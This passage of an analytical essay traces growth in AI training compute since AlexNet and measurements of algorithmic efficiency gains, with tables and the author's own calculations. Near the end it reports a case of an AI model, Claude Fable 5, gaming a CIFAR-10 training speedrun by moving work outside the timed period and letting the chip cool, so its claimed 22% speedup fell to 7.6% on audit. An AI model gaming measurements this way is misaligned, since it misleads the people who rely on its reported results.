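| AlexNet | Neural Machine Translation (2016) | 48 | 14,000-fold | 3.5 |
| Neural Machine Translation | GPT-3 (2020) | 44 | 47-fold | 7.9 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 (2023) | 34 | 68-fold | 5.5 |
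| GPT-4 | Grok 4 (2025) | 28 | 24-fold | 6.1 |

*(Own calculations.)*

The translation system's figure is a rough guess, so the break between the first two rows could be less sharp. Even so, nearly half of the 30 doublings happened in the first four years. An average that starts at AlexNet includes this burst, so it slightly overstates the later growth rate. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute doubled every 5.8 months.

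Epoch AI's slower growth rates have been much more accurate as forecasts. Its 2024 analysis extrapolated from GPT-3 to the largest training runs of 2023. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year gave 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, fall within those ranges. However, both models were also part of the data used to set the rates, so the test was only partly independent. Grok 4 is a fairer test because it came out after the analysis. The same method predicts between 3.7 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for July 2025, and Grok 4's 5.0 × 10^26 falls within that range (own calculation).

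### Why AlexNet's exact value matters less over a longer period

If AlexNet's training compute was *k* times the accepted figure, an annual growth factor measured from AlexNet over *T* years should be divided by the *T*-th root of *k*. A threefold error changes annual growth by a factor of 1.24 over the five years to AlphaGo Zero, but by only 1.09 over the 12.8 years to Grok 4.

| AlexNet's compute | Growth per year to AlphaGo Zero | Growth per year to Grok 4 |
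|---|---|---|
| A third of the standard figure | 14.8 times | 5.5 times |
| Standard figure | 12.0 times | 5.1 times |
| Three times the standard figure | 9.6 times | 4.7 times |
| Seven networks, 90 epochs of pre-training (30 times) | 6.1 times | 3.9 times |

*(Own calculations, with AlphaGo Zero at the value implied by OpenAI's 300,000-fold ratio.)*

If the estimate of AlexNet's training compute is off by 15%, about the largest error the 2012 paper allows, the growth rate from AlexNet to Grok 4 changes by 1%. The bottom row again counts more for AlexNet than for the later systems.

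AlexNet has little effect on a regression over hundreds of models. Its date is about eight years before the average in Epoch AI's table, but dozens of other models also fall in the early part of the fitted line. Making AlexNet's compute ten times larger would lower the slope by roughly 0.0015 orders of magnitude a year, about a fiftieth of the effect in the twelve-point fit. Growth would fall from 4.70 to 4.68 times a year (own calculation).

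An error in the compute estimate for the last training run affects a two-point comparison as much as an error in the estimate for the first. In the comparison from AlexNet to the present, the recent estimate is less certain.

### Recent models with undisclosed compute

Most leading developers no longer publish the details needed to count a model's training operations, as can be done for AlexNet. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) describes the exact compute of most frontier models as "often proprietary". It is a forecasting question about whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP by June 2027.

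Epoch AI fills some of the gaps with indirect evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, it used comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with a central value of 3.4 × 10^25. For Claude Opus 4, it had even less evidence and reasoned from the probable size of earlier Claude models and from what competitors were training at the time. It estimated a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and recorded 1.5 × 10^26, labeled "Speculative".

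The regression excludes models when there is too little evidence to estimate their training compute. Epoch AI's table of notable models has no entry for OpenAI's GPT-5, or for any of Google's Gemini models after February 2024. The entries for August and September 2025 are GLM 4.5, two open-weight models from OpenAI, and Qwen3-Max, and only Qwen3-Max used more than 10^25 FLOP. These gaps probably lower the recent end of the fitted line, because the missing models include some of the largest.

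The table stops in September 2025, so it has no models from 2026. Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, fourteen months after its release. Larger runs may be undisclosed, but there are also reasons to think that the largest runs did stop growing for a while. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that extra training after the main stage was more effective and didn't take the time to scale that up fully. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to exceed GPT-4.5 again. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, adds that companies were using much of their compute for experiments to find more efficient training methods.

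In December, Anthropic gave the clearest information about 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of how well its base models predict text, data that he says laboratories rarely share. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that limit includes the later stages of training as well as the first. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported both disclosures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

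A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is a fifth of Grok 4's total. A model at that ceiling in mid-2026 would have had 213 million times AlexNet's compute, a doubling every 6.0 months (own calculation). The statement also suggests that Epoch AI's value for Claude Opus 4 is high, although it doesn't cover models from 2025. It is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's table had only three such models by September 2025.

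But Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions that took more compute. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier speculated, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes this guess and notes that it roughly matches Epoch AI's long-run trend, but its author found no reliable estimates for recent models.

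These uncertainties make only a modest difference to the average since AlexNet:

| Assumption about the largest run | Increase since AlexNet | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, measured to its release in July 2025 | 1.1 billion-fold | 5.1 |
| Mythos at 10^27 FLOP, April 2026 | 2.1 billion-fold | 5.2 |
| Nothing larger than Grok 4 by December 2026 | 1.1 billion-fold | 5.7 |

*(Own calculations. The second row rests on Greenblatt's speculation.)*

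For growth since 2025 alone, the same assumptions give anything from a doubling every nine months to no growth at all.

Kaplan attributes the small runs to fast algorithmic progress, which he thinks has made a run's total compute a poor guide to a model's ability. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, although it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

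Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that each of five large developers uses for research, training and serving users. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 69 million GPU-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assumed, it would cost between $100 million and $210 million, or 1% to 2% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter (own calculation).

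## How is AlexNet used to measure gains in training efficiency?

By 2019, training a network to classify ImageNet photographs as well as AlexNet took about 1/44 of the compute that AlexNet had needed. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured this by holding accuracy fixed at AlexNet's level and tracking the compute needed to reach it. Their 2020 paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, reports that this amount halved about every 16 months.

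### The target and the measurements

Hernandez and Brown set a target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level that an open-source version of AlexNet reaches after 90 epochs. The original did better, with a single network scoring 81.8% on the 2012 contest's images. Hernandez and Brown list 83.0% for it, but that matches the Toronto team's result on the 2010 images. The Toronto team averaged predictions over ten patches of each image, while Hernandez and Brown used only a central crop.

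They trained most of the newer networks themselves, using public code with few changes. They noted how many epochs each needed to match AlexNet and calculated the compute by counting operations. These networks each set a new low, with dates and totals from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020):

| Network | Date | Epochs to target | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Teraflop/s-days | Reduction |
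|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.069 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but needed far fewer epochs of training. ShuffleNet reduced training compute mainly by doing less arithmetic per image. Some networks improved accuracy without reducing compute. VGG-11, for example, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but took 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

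A log-linear regression through the six networks in the table gives a halving time of 15.8 months (own calculation), close to the published 16. Moore's law would have cut the cost of the same training run 11-fold in those seven years. The gain in training efficiency multiplies the gain from Moore's law, so the cost could have fallen by a factor of about 480.

### Why the AlexNet figure differs from the 2018 one

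OpenAI's 2018 figure for AlexNet, 0.0054 pfs-days, is 5.4 teraflop/s-days. Hernandez and Brown have 3.1, mainly because they count a multiply-add as one operation. Their total is

90 × 0.77 × 10^9 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 3 ≈ 2.66 × 10^17,

where 0.77 × 10^9 is the number of multiply-adds per image. They call these FLOPs, as did an early version of *pytorch-OpCounter*, the tool they used for counting. With two FLOP per multiply-add, the total would be 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP, or 6.2 teraflop/s-days. That is 13% above the 2018 figure because they also used slightly higher numbers of images and of multiply-adds per image (own calculations).

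In the paper's appendix, a column headed "teraflop/s-days" gives 266.1 for AlexNet, but that figure is in petaFLOP. The formula below it omits the factor of three for the forward and backward passes, although the totals include it.

None of this affects the 44-fold reduction. The number of images, the factor of three and the convention for multiply-adds are the same for both networks, so they cancel:

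(90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

Errors in estimating training compute don't cancel if the figures for AlexNet and EfficientNet come from different sources. Dividing the 2018 figure for AlexNet by the 2020 figure for EfficientNet gives 5.4 ÷ 0.069 ≈ 78, which overstates the gain by a factor of almost 1.8.

An error in only one network's count changes the measured gain. The early version of *pytorch-OpCounter* lists 0.71 billion multiply-adds for AlexNet instead of 0.77 billion. The lower number matches the layer sizes of the one-column variant that Krizhevsky described in 2014, which has the same number of parameters as the tool's AlexNet. Using the lower number would reduce the gain to 41-fold (own calculations).

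### Effective compute

When OpenAI published the result, it compared compute to money, which has to be adjusted for inflation. A fixed amount of compute could achieve more in 2019 than in 2012. Effective compute adjusts for this by multiplying the compute used by the gain in efficiency. The product is an estimate of how much compute researchers would have needed to get the same results by scaling up the older methods.

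Hernandez and Brown combined the 300,000-fold growth in OpenAI's 2018 analysis with the efficiency gain up to 2018:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* calls its estimate of growth in effective compute more speculative than its other results. The estimate multiplies the 300,000-fold growth in training compute by the gain in efficiency, so any change to the 300,000-fold figure changes the estimate by the same factor. If AlphaGo Zero's self-play is excluded, compute grew 1,400-fold and effective compute 35,000-fold, less than 1/200 of the published 7.5-million-fold increase (own calculation).

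The two factors also describe different tasks. The 25-fold gain was measured on image classifiers with AlexNet's accuracy, while the 300,000-fold increase ends with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. Nobody has measured how much compute 2012 methods would have needed to play Go as well as AlphaGo Zero, or shown whether they could have done so.

Hernandez and Brown thought a factor of 25 was probably too low for the largest projects. They had found faster gains in translation and games, and their method measures gains only after a system has first reached the target performance. It therefore leaves out AlexNet's own advance, even though earlier methods might have needed vastly more compute to match its accuracy. They suggested that such advances could be worth a factor of 100 or more, but they did not measure this.

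### Was AlexNet a fair starting point?

AlexNet's last epochs added very little accuracy. The re-implementation reached 78.8% after 62 epochs and needed another 28 to gain the final 0.3 percentage points. If the Toronto team had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain, which means the training compute needed halved about every 17 months (halving time is own calculation).

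The newer networks also had a better training schedule. At first, many of them reached the target at exactly epoch 31, when the learning rate suddenly dropped. Hernandez and Brown made the rate fall gradually instead, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, but they kept the original stepwise schedule for AlexNet. Part of the 44-fold gain may therefore come from a change that would have helped AlexNet too.

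EfficientNet's developers produced its figure in a special training run with a shorter warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises. The run needed only four epochs, so one more would have lowered the gain from 44-fold to 36-fold (own calculation).

Other choices make the gain look smaller. Researchers had tuned the newer networks for final accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's accuracy quickly, and the re-implemented AlexNet probably started from better initial weights than the original.

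The count also leaves out the automated search that helped produce EfficientNet's design, whereas OpenAI's 2018 chart included every trial network in Neural Architecture Search. Excluding EfficientNet hardly changes the trend, as the compute needed halved every 15.7 months from AlexNet to ShuffleNet v2 (own calculation).

### Other accuracy levels and other tasks

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate of improvement would depend on the chosen accuracy, so they also measured it at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a more accurate network (92.9% top-5). They reported a tenfold gain in efficiency and a halving time of 17 months, and were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months they had found at AlexNet's accuracy.

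The agreement is weaker than it looks. ResNet came out in December 2015, so a tenfold gain by May 2019 means that the compute needed halved every 12.5 months. OpenAI's online list of results gives the reduction as 10, but its figures for the two networks, 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, imply a 23-fold gain, which would mean halving about every nine months (own calculations).

Gains on other tasks were faster, but over shorter periods:

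| Task | Reduction in compute | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (Seq2Seq to Transformer) | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go (AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero) | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (OpenAI Five to a later rerun) | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

Each of the two game-playing improvements came from a single laboratory, so Hernandez and Brown cautioned against comparing them with the work of a whole field. The translation improvement is measured from an ensemble of Seq2Seq networks, which used 5.5 times as much compute as the single network on the 2018 chart (own calculation).

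### A faster estimate for image classification

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed for a given ImageNet accuracy halves every nine months. Instead of retraining networks to one target, they fitted a statistical model to published results, building on a dataset of 124 models. In the model, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and effective compute is

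*C* = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute),

with compute measured in multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Doubling compute adds 0.154 × ln 2 ≈ 0.107 to *C*, and a year of better methods adds 0.159. A year of progress is therefore worth about 1.5 doublings, or one every 8.1 months (own calculation). Erdil and Besiroglu's nine months is an average from bootstrapping. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so it includes Hernandez and Brown's 16.

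The model also gives a separate halving time for each accuracy level:

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's first guess. Progress looks faster at high accuracies because older methods would need enormous amounts of compute to reach them. No early network came close to 88%, so the last row depends heavily on extrapolation.

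Hernandez and Brown's rate is slower than Erdil and Besiroglu's probably because of the choice of networks and the form of the statistical model. For instance, Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations and models found by architecture search, which are the basis of the 44-fold result. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the slower rate to the low target, but their own model gives 7.7 months at a 60% target, which is close to AlexNet's level, so the target explains little of the gap. They also suggest that re-implementations hide progress in software such as faster GPU libraries. This explanation is also weak, because a faster library shortens training without reducing the number of operations.

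They also seem to have paired the compute of a single AlexNet network with the accuracy of seven networks averaged together. They put AlexNet's top-1 accuracy at around 63%, and in one place give it as 36.7%, which is an error rate. The 2012 paper reports an error of 36.7% for the seven averaged networks and 40.7% for the single network that took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The mismatch probably has little effect on a fit to so many models.

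### Does the gain depend on the size of the run?

Reaching a fixed accuracy target takes less compute as methods improve, so the test measures efficiency at ever smaller scales. EfficientNet reached AlexNet's accuracy with about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP (own calculation, two FLOP per multiply-add). ShuffleNet did well partly because it is small. In Hernandez and Brown's training, it finished at 64.6% top-1 accuracy, not far above AlexNet. They also found that shrinking a ResNet-50 to suit the target more than doubled its efficiency. Such gains don't necessarily help someone training a much larger network.

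Other methods help large training runs most, so measuring progress with an AlexNet-level target would largely miss their gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design for processing text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They concluded that gains at small scales have been much slower than researchers had assumed, and that the measured rate depends on which older method is used as the reference. They tested only language models, mostly small ones, so it is unknown how far this applies to image classifiers.

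Gundlach later measured efficiency gains at a fixed target in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), he finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year, close to the 1.7 times implied by a 16-month halving time. Gains were slightly larger for smaller models, and the contest's founder expects that some of the tricks won't work at larger scales.

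Contests to train a model faster can reward tricks that don't improve the training itself. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, the company Fulcrum describes asking AI models to speed up the training of an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 appeared to cut the time by 22%, but an audit lowered that figure to 7.6%. The model had moved some work outside the timed period and let the chip cool down before each run. Hernandez and Brown counted operations instead of measuring time, so cooling the chip would not have changed their results.

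### Fixed targets for newer models

Researchers now use similar methods for language models, with very different results. MIRI, a research institute, looked for the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level halves every two months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such trends often rest on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

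The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for policymakers, still cites the older 44-fold gain in vision. It also states that training efficiency in image classification and other areas improves tenfold every two to five years. A halving time of 16 months gives a tenfold gain in 4.4 years, and a halving time of nine months gives the same gain in 2.5 years (own calculation).

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the nine-month estimate as one of four inputs to a model of whether AI research could accelerate itself without more compute. Tadepalli gives it a weight of one sixth because the model concerns the compute needed to run AI researchers, not to train image classifiers. The four estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and uncertainty about the rate they measure accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the model's result.
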